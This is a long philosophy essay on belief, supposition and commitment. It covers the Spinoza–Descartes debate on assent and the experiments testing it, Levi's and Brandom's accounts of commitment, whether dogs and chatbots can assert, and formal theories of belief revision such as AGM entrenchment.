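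Frege would not have described the proof this way. He held that one can infer only from what one has acknowledged as true, so strictly speaking nobody infers anything from a supposition. On his account, the mathematician asserts a series of conditionals, each with the supposition as its "if" clause. The systems of natural deduction that Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski published in the 1930s instead let a reasoner assume line 1 temporarily and drop the assumption at the end. On both accounts, she can work out the consequences of a claim without accepting it.

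An observer who saw only the five lines could not tell the mathematician from a student who really believes that √2 is a fraction. But the student might start looking for *p* and *q*, or rely on their existence in some other calculation. The mathematician lets the supposition combine with everything she knows about even numbers, without using anything that depends on it outside the proof. This helps sharpen Stich's idea of inferential integration. A supposition can combine with as many of a thinker's beliefs as a belief can, but its consequences don't become further beliefs.

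### Descartes and Spinoza on assent

In the fourth of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes assigned understanding and assent to different faculties. The intellect presents ideas, and the will affirms them, denies them or holds back. He thought people go wrong because the will reaches further than the intellect, so they assent to things they don't clearly perceive. The remedy is to withhold assent in those cases. But when he perceived something very clearly, he found that he couldn't help judging it to be true.

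In the *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza argued that having an idea is already a way of affirming something, and that no separate act of will is needed. He complained that his opponents treated ideas as if they were mute pictures on a panel. If a mind perceived a winged horse and nothing else, he argued, it would take the horse to be present and would have no reason to doubt it. It could deny that the horse exists only if it also had another idea that ruled the horse out. For Spinoza, suspending judgement is seeing that one doesn't perceive the matter adequately, rather than freely choosing to hold back.

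Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, turn this dispute into a prediction about memory. They compare the mind to a library that needs to tell fiction from non-fiction. Descartes's librarian reads each new book and then tags it red for fiction or blue for non-fiction, so an untagged book has not been assessed. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until it is tagged. The two systems give different answers about a book only if the librarian is interrupted before finishing. If the mind works like Spinoza's librarian, interrupting it should make people mistake false claims for true ones, but not true claims for false ones.

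### Interrupted learning

In the first of their three experiments, 35 female students at the University of Texas tried to learn nonsense words presented as Hopi. A computer displayed 28 statements, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared for three seconds. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after this label, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. Later the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" with "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

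The second experiment used smiling men instead of statements. Twenty female students learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending. This time, an interrupted student had to decide whether a tone was high or low. The experimenters discarded two students' results.

| Correct answers | True, uninterrupted | True, interrupted | False, uninterrupted | False, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
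| Invented words | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

Interruption impaired memory for what was false but not for what was true, as the Spinozan model predicts. In the second experiment, the label came before the face on half the trials, and this made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues infer that people can't decide in advance to treat what is coming as false.

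The percentages are limited evidence. Each student in the first experiment saw only two interrupted false statements. A student who has come to believe one of these should answer "true", and the share of such answers rose from 21% to 33%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). That rise accounts for 12 of the 20 points of lost accuracy. The other 8 points went to "no information", "never seen" or no answer, none of which indicates belief. In the second experiment, each student saw only one interrupted face of each kind, such as one false face with the label first. With 18 students, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from seeing the label first.

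The third experiment did not use interruption. Thirty students, one of whom did not follow the instructions, learned twenty facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, such as that it has white fur. They then saw true and false statements about glarks, and either judged whether a statement was true or just read it as fast as possible. They judged false statements correctly 83.1% of the time, but 75.5% of the time when they had speed-read the same statement about ten seconds earlier. For true statements, speed-reading raised accuracy from 91.6% to 95.9%.

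On the Spinozan account, speed-reading a statement left the students with a representation of it as true. A more ordinary explanation is that they recognised the statement and mistook it for one of the facts they had learned. Gilbert and colleagues reply that seeing a false statement earlier did not make the students less accurate if they had judged it at the time. That is true, but a student who has already judged a statement can remember her answer. Either way, the students still rejected three out of four false statements that they had speed-read, so if they believed them at first, they seldom kept believing them.

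### False crime reports

Misremembering a statement such as "a twyrin is a doctor" as labelled true doesn't show that someone believes it, so Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, looked at decisions. As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe the study, participants read reports of robberies and played the part of the judge. The colour of the print showed which statements in the reports were true and which were false. The false statements made the crime sound worse for some participants and more excusable for others. Some participants also had to watch for a particular digit among numbers on the screen. All participants then recommended prison terms of up to twenty years.

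*Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, a 2007 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the average prison sentences that participants recommended. Those who could concentrate recommended about 7 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and about 6 when they excused it. Distracted participants recommended about 11 years and just under 6. In a third experiment, time pressure similarly affected how much people liked a student they had read about.

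This is better evidence of belief than the memory tests. The false statements affected what the participants did with the rest of the report, which is roughly what integration requires. But a distracted reader may not have noticed the colour of some statements, or may have forgotten it by the time she chose a punishment. She would then have believed a statement that, as far as she knew, was evidence in the case. Someone who agreed with Descartes that belief comes after understanding would expect that too. The results show that distraction makes it harder to discount false information. Whether they also show that people believe the information before discounting it depends on how one explains why distraction had no matching effect on true information.

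### Guesses, and what people already know

One explanation is that people who have forgotten a label tend to guess "true". Let *d* be the probability that someone remembers a statement's label, and *g* the probability that she guesses "true" if she doesn't. She will be right about a true statement with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*, and right about a false one with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *g*). Suppose that *g* is 0.7 and that interruption reduces *d* from 0.4 to 0.1 for both kinds of statement. Accuracy then falls from 82% to 73% on true statements and from 58% to 37% on false ones. Accuracy falls more for false statements even though interruption impairs memory for both labels equally.

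A constant tendency to guess "true" would still lower accuracy on true statements a little, and in the Hopi experiment accuracy did not fall at all. But with two interrupted true statements per student, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of nine points. Gilbert and colleagues considered guessing, and pointed out that when students misjudged a statement they had never seen, they called it false more often than true. However, the relevant guess is about a statement the student recognises but whose label she can't remember. People may well assume that something they remember from a lesson was true. The "no information" button didn't quite fit this case either, because it was for statements that had come without a label.

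Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, gave some participants an "unsure" option. Distraction increased the number of "true" answers only among those who had to choose between "true" and "false". Street and Richardson (2015) also allowed for guessing, and their results supported Descartes's view.

The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* describes similar work by Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder, who used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. In 2013, they gave people statements from three sources and told some of them beforehand that one source was always right and another always wrong. These participants remembered equally well which statements were true and which were false. Nadarevic and Erdfelder later repeated the interruption procedure. Interruption harmed memory for both labels with trivia statements, but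 only for "true" with the nonsense words, which is the reverse of what Gilbert and colleagues had found. Neither librarian would produce this pattern, and Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggest that people tag a statement as true, as false, or not at all, depending on the situation.

Another criticism concerns the statements used in the earlier experiments. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing, since it could be anything else, whereas learning that a man is not a liberal tells you something about him. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, showed 20 Princeton students photographs of people with statements about them. When a statement was uninformative if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", interruption led students to misremember false statements as true, as in the earlier experiments. When it was informative if false, interruption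 had no such effect. For example, students who learned that someone was not a liberal may have remembered that person directly as conservative, without first storing "liberal" and then rejecting it.

The second experiment tested what people do with a claim before they know whether it is true. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", then quickly decided whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was a word. They took 626 milliseconds on average if they knew the statement was true, 721 if they knew it was false, and 698 if they did not know yet. If understanding a statement meant believing it, the 698 should have been close to 626. A Spinozan could fairly reply that the speed of recognising a word is a poor measure of belief, but remembering a label is a poor measure too.

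The Spinozan pattern also depends on background knowledge. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann (2009) found it for statements that people knew little about, such as "toothpaste contains sulfur", but not for statements like "soft soap is edible", which people easily recognised as false even when distracted. This result is evidence more clearly against the two-step model that psychologists named after Spinoza than against Spinoza himself, though it is usually counted against him. In his own example, the mind affirms the winged horse only if it has no other idea that excludes it, and someone who knows what soap is already has an idea that excludes its being edible.

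Eric Mandelbaum defends a strong version of the two-step model in *Thinking Is Believing* (2014). He argues that people automatically believe every proposition that comes to mind, even in imagination, and that rejecting one takes a separate effort. In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, Helton is not certain that Mandelbaum is right, and notes that his view conflicts with the common idea that people are strongly inclined to believe in line with the evidence. Some findings do seem to favour Mandelbaum's view. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) cite many studies in which people based judgements about themselves or others on information that experimenters had explicitly marked as false. But if participants had good reason to trust the information before they learned it was false, its lasting influence doesn't show that merely understanding it would have made them believe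 it.

On balance, the experiments support a weaker claim than Mandelbaum's, namely that people often treat a new statement as true when they are distracted and know nothing that counts against it. The experiments don't show that people believe every claim they understand, and the results for informative statements and familiar subjects suggest that people don't.

### If Spinoza was right

If further experiments vindicated Mandelbaum, Premise 4 would need a qualification, because nobody could grasp a claim for the first time without believing it. Premise 5, that belief adds commitment to grasp, would be backwards, because commitment would come with understanding and doubt would later remove it. The actor learning his part would briefly believe that a bridge was closed, and we would need to explain how he stopped believing it.

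This first acceptance doesn't seem to amount to commitment in either of the senses distinguished earlier. A student who takes a twyrin to be a doctor until the word "false" appears is hardly answerable for the claim, and she gives it up within a second or so if nothing interrupts her. One could therefore say that understanding a claim involves representing it as true by default, and reserve "belief" for what the thinker still accepts after having a chance to reject it. Singh's point that imagining and assuming also represent a claim as true would support that choice. Mandelbaum would object that a state which can add years to a prison sentence deserves to be called a belief, and he may be right about the distracted judges.

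The conclusion about proof by contradiction would hold in any case. The mathematician might briefly believe that √2 is a fraction each time she read line 1, but she would have rejected that claim long before she reached line 4, and she would still be deducing from it.

The route-planning program is harder to classify, because nothing inside it distinguishes news from a supposition. A follower of Spinoza might say that it accepts whatever it holds, since it has no means of rejecting anything. A follower of Frege could answer that judging a claim means going beyond merely considering it, so a system that can't suppose a claim without accepting it can't judge the claim either.

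## What it is to be committed to a claim

"Commitment" in premise 5 has two senses, which can be called answerability and hold. Answerability is a norm that requires a person to give reasons for a claim, and either to accept what follows from it or to withdraw it. Hold is how strongly she resists giving up the claim, which is a fact about her and not a norm she can fail to meet.

A person can be answerable for a claim that has little hold on her, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the duty officer at a city's traffic desk tells callers all morning that the bridge is closed. She is going by the last report from the barrier and will say the opposite as soon as a new one arrives, so the claim has hardly any hold on her. But she is fully answerable for it. A caller who missed a flight because of what she said can ask how she knew, and she can't answer by saying that she would have changed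 her mind at once if corrected.

If an engineer makes the bridge's entry in the route-planning program read-only, nothing anyone types will change it, but the program has no obligation to justify it. Human examples are less clear-cut. A man whose grandmother taught him that crossing a bridge on a Friday is unlucky may still take the ferry every Friday while insisting that the idea is nonsense. The idea strongly influences his behavior, but he isn't answerable for it as he would be if he had asserted it. The objection that he ought to be able to defend the idea if he really believes it assumes that every belief makes the believer answerable, which is a large assumption.

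### Commitment and performance

Isaac Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, distinguishes what a person is committed to believing from how far they fulfil that commitment. In his example, Jones fully believes that Bill is the father of Joe. This can mean that Jones is obliged to have certain dispositions, such as to say yes if asked whether Bill is Joe's father, and to include Joe in a party for all of Bill's children. It can also mean that he has some of these dispositions or has acted on them, perhaps by saying yes. If Jones then learns that Joe is married to Sue, he becomes committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, though the thought may not have crossed his mind. Working this out later improves his performance without changing his commitments.

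Nobody fulfils all their commitments. Levi blames limited memory, limited powers of calculation and emotional disturbance, and says that a person who falls short is obliged to try to do better. His theory describes the beliefs a person ought to hold after changing her mind, but not how she will reach them. He compares it with the study of equilibrium states in thermodynamics.

In *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, Olsson (2006) says that such a commitment can be seen as a promise to believe, although Levi finds important differences between the two. The comparison helps explain how someone can be bound to believe something she hasn't thought of, since a person can promise to pay a friend's expenses without knowing the total. But it also makes belief look more voluntary than it seems to be. Quine and others took beliefs to be dispositions that experience produces in us, and it makes little sense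 to ask people to justify what they don't control. Levi answered that people control their commitments. Olsson objects that a theory of commitments is empty unless undertaking a commitment makes a person more likely to believe, and that Quine would presumably deny that it does. A commuter looking at a lowered barrier could promise to believe that the bridge is open, but it is hard to see how she would keep the promise.

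Levi's commitments mostly concern what follows from a belief rather than what supports it. He agreed with the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce that people don't have to justify to themselves what they already fully believe, only a decision to change their minds. Olsson illustrates this with the American leaders who, before the invasion of Iraq, presumably regarded it as settled that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. On this view, they owed themselves no justification for that belief, though they arguably owed one to the public and the United Nations. Levi also held that a person can be certain of everything she now believes and still accept that new evidence may change her view.

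### Giving and asking for reasons

Robert Brandom's *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality* treats assertion as a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts that a colour swatch is red undertakes a commitment, because she ought then to be prepared to assert that it is coloured. She also accepts that others may, at least in some circumstances, ask what entitles her to the claim. She is entitled to it if she has reasons for it or some other licence to make it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green".

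A parrot could produce the sounds "The swatch is red", but Brandom thinks it would assert nothing, because it has no idea what it would be committing itself to. He allows that a person might have an isolated belief, such as that cows look goofy, while insisting that nothing follows from it, but he cannot make sense of a person whose beliefs are all like that.

To see how the scoring works, suppose the commuter has read the notice and tells her colleague that the bridge is closed. He concludes aloud that the 14 will take the diversion. A driver who overhears them says he has just crossed the bridge and it is open. All three know the 14's route and the rule about closed bridges. A speaker normally has the benefit of the doubt until somebody has grounds for a challenge, and she can answer it by giving a reason or by referring the challenger to whoever told her.

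| | Commuter | Colleague | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the commuter speaks | Committed to the closure and to the diversion of the 14; entitled to both, with the notice as her reason | No new commitment, but he may repeat her claim and refer challengers to her | No new commitment |
| After the colleague speaks | No change | Committed to the closure and the diversion; his entitlement rests on hers | No new commitment |
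| After the driver speaks | Still committed to both, but she must now defend them or withdraw | Still committed to both; if she withdraws, he needs a reason of his own | Committed to the bridge's being open, and so not entitled to call it closed |

The commuter is committed to the claim about the diversion before her colleague mentions it, just as Jones is committed to the claim about Sue. The driver's remark doesn't remove anyone else's commitments, but it changes what they have to do to keep them. If the commuter answered, "All right, it's open," without taking back what she said before, she would be committed to both claims but not entitled to either.

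In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom describes the significance of a speech act as the difference it makes to the commitments and entitlements that someone attributes and acknowledges. Each person therefore keeps a separate score, and the scores can differ, which the table does not show. The driver, who trusts his own eyes, may already think that the commuter has no entitlement, while she thinks that the notice is good enough.

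Brandom compares commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison cannot be right, and doubts that commitment in Brandom's sense is a normative notion at all. One difficulty is that a person who has an obligation to do something normally has permission to do it too, but the commuter could be committed to two claims without being entitled to either. Perhaps "she is committed to it" sometimes means only that it follows from what she said.

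### Beliefs that nobody has put together

In *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, Williams describes a murder case that makes the difference between following and being obliged easier to see. Beth insists that the butler did not murder the gardener, but she believes four other things.

1. The murderer was in the toolshed at midnight.
2. The person in the toolshed was over six feet tall.
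3. The murderer was a member of staff.
4. The butler is the only member of staff over six feet tall.

Her friend Ada points out that it must have been the butler. On Williams's account, Beth was committed to this conclusion before Ada said so. That seems right, because Ada gives her no new evidence and only shows her what her own beliefs imply. But Beth doesn't have to believe that the butler did it. She can give up one of the four premises instead, and she should if she knows that the butler was in Paris that night. She can't reasonably keep all four and still insist that he is innocent.

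The butler's guilt follows from the premises on any logic that Beth is likely to accept. Williams's second example uses a step that she doesn't accept. Ada wants to persuade Beth that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let *r* be √2 raised to the power √2. If *r* is rational, it is an example. If *r* is irrational, then *r* raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals √2 raised to the power (√2 × √2), which is √2 squared, or 2. Beth accepts both conditionals. But she is an intuitionist about logic, so she won't assume that *r* is either rational or irrational without a proof of one or the other, and she denies that she is committed to the conclusion. Ada replies that classical logic is correct and that Beth is committed whether she admits it or not.

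Williams calls Ada's conception of commitment externalist and Beth's internalist, and favours the internalist one as an account of what matters to rationality. It seems unfair to call Beth irrational for refusing a step she rejects on principle. But internalism implies that the fewer rules of inference a person accepts, the less she is committed to, and someone who accepted none would be committed only to what she said. Premise 3 of the two-part account deals with that extreme case, because a person who accepted no inferences wouldn't understand what she was saying.

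Both conceptions face the same puzzle. Suppose Ada believes the axioms of arithmetic but, having been misinformed, also believes that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Williams takes the theorem to follow from the axioms, so Ada's beliefs are contradictory. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so Ada is committed to believing everything, including that the moon is made of green cheese. The same is true of most of us, since most of us have some hidden inconsistency in our beliefs.

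Part of the puzzle disappears if commitment lets a person either accept a consequence or withdraw something, because nobody has to believe the claim about green cheese. But Ada still doesn't know what to withdraw. Levi faced a similar problem when Olsson objected that a person with inconsistent full beliefs has no sound basis for deliberating about which to drop. Levi came to say that such a person must escape by routine, not deliberation. Williams looks for help in Stalnaker's theory, on which a person can be in several belief states that are each consistent but conflict with one another, as Lewis's beliefs about Princeton did. This would stop Ada's mistake from spreading. However, Beth's four beliefs might also be in different states, and then she would have no commitment about the butler until she brought them together.

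### Using a claim without believing it

A lawyer who accepts his client's innocence in court is a standard example of acceptance without belief. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) treats belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. The lawyer can choose the policy but not the feeling. Cohen added that a person who accepts certain claims is committed to accepting whatever she sees follows from them, but that feeling they are true carries no such commitment, which is awkward for the two-part account.

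Courtroom practice partly supports his view. A lawyer who argues that his client was at home all evening cannot then argue that she saw the real thief outside the bank. The prosecution will hold him to his first argument, whatever he privately thinks.

Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), stressed that what a person accepts can vary with the situation, though what she believes should not. Someone planning building work may take it for granted that the cost will be at the top of the estimates, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If she were betting on the final bill, she would name a lower figure. Levi, as Olsson explains, wanted people to treat the same things as settled in practical and theoretical matters. He could say that the planner doesn't take the high cost for granted and is only preparing for an outcome she regards as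 possible.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen applied the distinction to science, arguing that a physicist who accepts a theory about electrons need believe only what it implies about observable things. Accepting it also commits her to a research programme. She will try to explain new results in the theory's terms and will answer her students' questions as if she believed all of it. If a student asks why she uses the theory, she owes him a reason for using it, but not necessarily a reason for believing that electrons exist.

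Belief is therefore not the only attitude that involves commitment. Sanders (2019), in *Commitments of Rationality*, argues that belief, acceptance and supposition each bring commitments of their own when a person forms them consciously. The mathematician's commitments to the consequences of her supposition end with the proof, and the lawyer's end with the trial. The commuter's belief about the bridge has no such limit. If she tells her colleague that it is closed and her husband that it is open, she can't excuse herself by saying that these were separate conversations. Singh's phrase "commitment to the truth" is thus better than the bare word "commitment" in premise 5, because the lawyer is committed only to arguing as if his client were innocent.

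### Whether an animal can believe without answering for it

A dog that hears a car and goes to the door is the hardest case for the view that answerability is part of belief.

1. If answerability is part of belief, then nothing that is incapable of answerability has beliefs.
2. A dog is incapable of answerability, because it can't give a reason or withdraw a claim.
3. The dog at the door believes that its owner is home.
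4. So answerability is not part of belief.

Brandom would presumably reject the third premise. In his lectures *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he distinguishes sentience, which people share with many animals, from the kind of understanding that only language makes possible. Marcus would accept the premise but say that "believe" has a different sense when applied to the dog. Neither reply works well for small children. A two-year-old who says that Daddy is home can't defend the claim, and her parents don't expect her to. She comes to owe reasons gradually, over several years. It would be odd if she had no beliefs until then, or if "believe" changed its meaning at some point in her childhood.

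The main rival view takes belief to be a disposition to act. Engel (2005) traces this idea from Alexander Bain and Peirce to Frank Ramsey and the functionalists of recent decades. On this view, the dog and a person who goes to the door for the same reason can be in the same kind of state, but only the person has to explain herself if the car turns out to be the neighbour's. A defender of this view still has to explain why belief makes people answerable when thirst, for example, does not. A plausible explanation is that a belief can be mistaken, and someone who can recognise mistakes ought to correct them. Answerability would then come from having beliefs and being able to assess them.

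The explanation fits the dog and the child, but it doesn't refute Brandom, who thinks that claims get their content from their role in giving and asking for reasons. If he is right, nothing in the dog's head has the content that its owner is home, however reliably it goes to the door. The dog's expectation may still have some content that no English sentence captures well. It seems better to allow that the dog has a belief and to limit the answerability version of premise 5 to believers who can give reasons.

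### Whether a chatbot can answer for what it says

A language model that prints "The bridge is closed, so the 14 will take the diversion" can do much more than the parrot. If the user asks how it knows, it may print a link to the notice. If she says she has just driven across, it may print a retraction. Such behaviour is part of the case for what Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, call the Thesis of Chatbot Assertion, which is that chatbots can assert things and that some of their current output is assertion. Williams and Bayne try to do justice to both the thesis and the objections to it by proposing an intermediate category, proto-assertion, which puts chatbots in a position like that of a child who is starting to talk.

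Sambrotta (2026) thinks even this concedes too much, and argues roughly as follows in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*.

1. To assert a claim is to undertake a commitment.
2. Only a speaker who responds to norms of inference as norms can undertake a commitment.
3. A language model has learned which words tend to follow which, and its output merely conforms to patterns that resemble those norms.
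4. So a language model doesn't assert anything.

Sambrotta calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody undertakes the commitments. The third premise is the weakest, because it describes pretraining better than post-training, in which engineers also reward correct answers. Sambrotta replies that such feedback only adjusts statistics, whereas adults who correct a child treat her as responsible for what she said. But users treat chatbots that way too when they demand sources or complain about errors. Brandom himself allows that commitments and entitlements may be social statuses, which people's attitudes create. If they are, facts about training alone can't settle whether chatbots undertake commitments.

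Being treated as answerable is not enough for commitment, since people treat even vending machines that way when they shout at them. A proposal that Sambrotta discusses also requires that an asserter's outputs have the function of describing things and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. Post-training for accuracy may give a chatbot's outputs that function, but it is harder to imagine how people could sanction a chatbot. A person who misleads her friends loses their trust and usually minds losing it. A chatbot that has just retracted its claim about the bridge may print the same claim to another user a minute later, because the retraction did not change its weights. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau makes the related point that a model may refer to things successfully and still produce false or unstable claims about them.

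Another way to deny that chatbots make assertions is to say that users pretend they do. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe, and that people can still learn from them, somewhat as scientists learn from instruments. This view explains how a chatbot could be useful without being answerable, but it is less convincing about a passenger who misses her train because of what a chatbot printed, since she didn't think she was pretending.

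Kublikowski (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, considers the objection that a chess program already has commitments and entitlements, because the rules oblige it to make legal moves and allow it to move on its turn. He replies that the program lacks consciousness. But a contract can bind a company, which isn't conscious either.

A chatbot's outputs might be assertions by whoever deploys it. This is plausible when an organisation puts a chatbot on its own website to speak for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The idea is much less plausible for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer has probably never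 considered whether a particular bridge is closed. Sambrotta objects that in typical uses the chatbot does not speak for any clearly identifiable party.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also denies that this approach can account for who is responsible. Speakers owe their responsibility to a particular person. If the commuter misinforms her colleague, she owes him an explanation, and a stranger can't simply provide one in her place. Löhr finds that the responsibility for a chatbot's words seems to belong to the chatbot, and concludes that either these machines don't speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. For general-purpose chatbots, denying that they speak seems to require less revision. People already get information from maps and thermometers, which assert nothing, and they can hold a company liable for a dangerous product without regarding the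 product as something the company said.

Kublikowski also argues that an AI system has no beliefs because it lacks consciousness. A lack of answerability alone wouldn't show that it has no beliefs. If a dog can believe that its owner is home without owing anyone a reason, a chatbot might likewise believe that the bridge is closed.

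## Formal measures of what a belief costs to give up

According to premise 6 of the two-part account, commitment to a claim shows in what a thinker would lose or have to rework on giving it up. Applying this premise requires a way to compare those losses. Philosophers, logicians and cognitive scientists have proposed several, most of them attempts to make an idea of Quine's precise.

### Quine's fabric of belief

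Quine (1951), in *Two dogmas of empiricism*, compares everything people believe, from casual facts of geography to the laws of logic, to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, some belief has to change, but the experience doesn't determine which one. Suppose the commuter believes that the bridge is closed and that if it is closed, the bus is late. Then the bus arrives on time. She can conclude that the bridge is open, or that its closure doesn't delay the bus. She can also keep both beliefs and decide that she misread the clock. Quine thought that people could keep any statement if they made drastic enough changes elsewhere, for instance by pleading hallucination. He also thought that any statement could be revised, and noted that people had proposed changing a law of logic to deal with problems in physics.

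Quine says that in practice we have a "natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible". Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street will give up the belief that there are some, and not revise physics. Quine is describing what people do, and he adds that conservatism and the search for simplicity both influence such choices, but he doesn't give either a weight.

Quine also doesn't say how to measure a disturbance. We can't count the beliefs that change, because "the bridge is closed and the bus is late" could count as one belief or two. We can't use a belief's closeness to the middle of the fabric either, because Quine explains closeness partly by how likely people are to revise a statement. If that is what being in the middle means, it can't also explain why people are reluctant to revise the statements there.

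### Ranking beliefs by entrenchment

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard formal theory of belief change, known by their initials as AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, the theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, including everything that follows from them. In Levi's terms, the set contains her commitments rather than the beliefs she actually holds.

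Contraction means removing a sentence from the set, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what remains. To accept news that contradicts her beliefs, a person first contracts them until the contradiction is gone, then adds the news. Logic alone doesn't determine which other sentences to remove. In 1988, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed that entrenchment determines this, and that any ranking by entrenchment should meet five conditions.

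1. If A is at most as entrenched as B, and B is at most as entrenched as C, then A is at most as entrenched as C.
2. If A logically implies B, then A is at most as entrenched as B. (Anyone who gives up B has to give up A too, or B would still follow.)
3. "A and B" is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts. (To give up the conjunction, it is enough to give up the weaker part.)
4. If a person's beliefs are consistent, the claims at the very bottom of the ranking are exactly those she doesn't believe.
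5. Only logical truths are at the very top.

Given such a ranking, when a person gives up A, she keeps another belief B only if "A or B" is more entrenched than A. (If A is a logical truth, her beliefs don't change.) Adam Grove found a way to picture this test. Possibilities are ranked by how remote they are from what the person believes, and a claim's entrenchment is the remoteness of the nearest possibility in which it is false. "A or B" is false only where both A and B are false, so B passes the test if it is true in all of the nearest possibilities in which A is false.

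The commuter first believes that the bridge is closed and the bus is late, so she gives that possibility remoteness 0. Suppose she ranks "closed and on time" at 1, "open and late" at 2, and "open and on time" at 3. She now has to give up the belief that the bus is late.

| Claim | Nearest possibility in which it is false | Entrenchment | Entrenchment of "the bus is late, or this claim is true" |
|---|---|---|---|
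| The bus is late | Closed and on time | 1 | 1 |
| The bridge is closed | Open and late | 2 | 3 |
| If the bridge is closed, the bus is late | Closed and on time | 1 | 1 |

She keeps the claim that the bridge is closed, because 3 is greater than 1, but loses the conditional claim about the bus, because 1 is not greater than 1. She is then sure of the closure and undecided about the bus, so when she adds that the bus is on time, she believes "closed and on time". If she had ranked "open and on time" at 1 and "closed and on time" at 3, she would have kept the conditional and given up the closure.

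The outcome therefore depends entirely on the ranking, and the five conditions allow either one. Gärdenfors wanted entrenchment to reflect explanatory power and informational value, so that people would normally keep a law of nature and give up a belief about a single fact. That seems to favour keeping the general claim about the bus, although a commuter who has just seen the barrier down would be right to keep the belief about the closure. Doyle (2010), in *Toward a quantitative theory of belief change*, complains that theories of entrenchment don't try to explain why one belief becomes more entrenched than another, and so predict very little. His model derives entrenchment from a person's reasons and preferences, and uses an analogy with mechanical work to measure how difficult a change of belief is.

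Under the same ranking, if the commuter instead gives up her belief that the bridge is closed, she still believes that the bus was late, because the nearest possibility in which the bridge is open is "open and late". That is reasonable if she read about the delay on the departures board, but strange if she only inferred it from the closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe believes each independently. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

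AGM can represent this only by giving the two men different rankings. Some logicians prefer a belief base, which lists only the beliefs a person holds independently. A derived belief is then dropped automatically when it loses its support. If the commuter's base contains just the closure and the conditional, giving up the closure removes her belief that the bus is late. This is closer to what premise 6 requires, because what a person must rework depends on which of her beliefs support which others.

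AGM also implies that if a person gives up a claim and later accepts it again, she recovers everything she lost. This principle, called Recovery, is the most disputed part of the theory. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. According to Recovery, she should then believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter. This is because her original beliefs implied that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter, and AGM contraction keeps that conditional.

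Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco avoid Recovery with a stricter test: when someone gives up A, B survives only if it is more entrenched than A. The result for the bridge is the same. But if a scholar is more attached to her belief that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* than to her belief that her car is parked outside, the stricter test makes her give up the belief about her car whenever she gives up the one about Shakespeare. Belief bases have neither problem, so they seem the better choice here, though somebody still has to decide what goes into the base.

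### What a belief is worth to an inquirer

Levi held that a person who gives up a belief loses information. In *Contraction*, Arló-Costa and Levi (2006) treat contraction, the giving up of a belief, as a decision about how to lose as little informational value as possible. They claim that this approach captures the idea of minimal change and is compatible with keeping whatever is better entrenched than the belief given up.

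Levi couldn't use probability to measure the loss, because on his view a person gives probability one to everything she fully believes. Counting the possibilities that a belief excludes doesn't help either. The commuter's beliefs rule out three of the four possibilities. If she gives up only the conditional, she has two left, "closed and late" and "closed and on time". If she gives up only the closure, she also has two, "closed and late" and "open and on time". She loses the same amount of information either way, so her choice has to depend on how much she values each piece.

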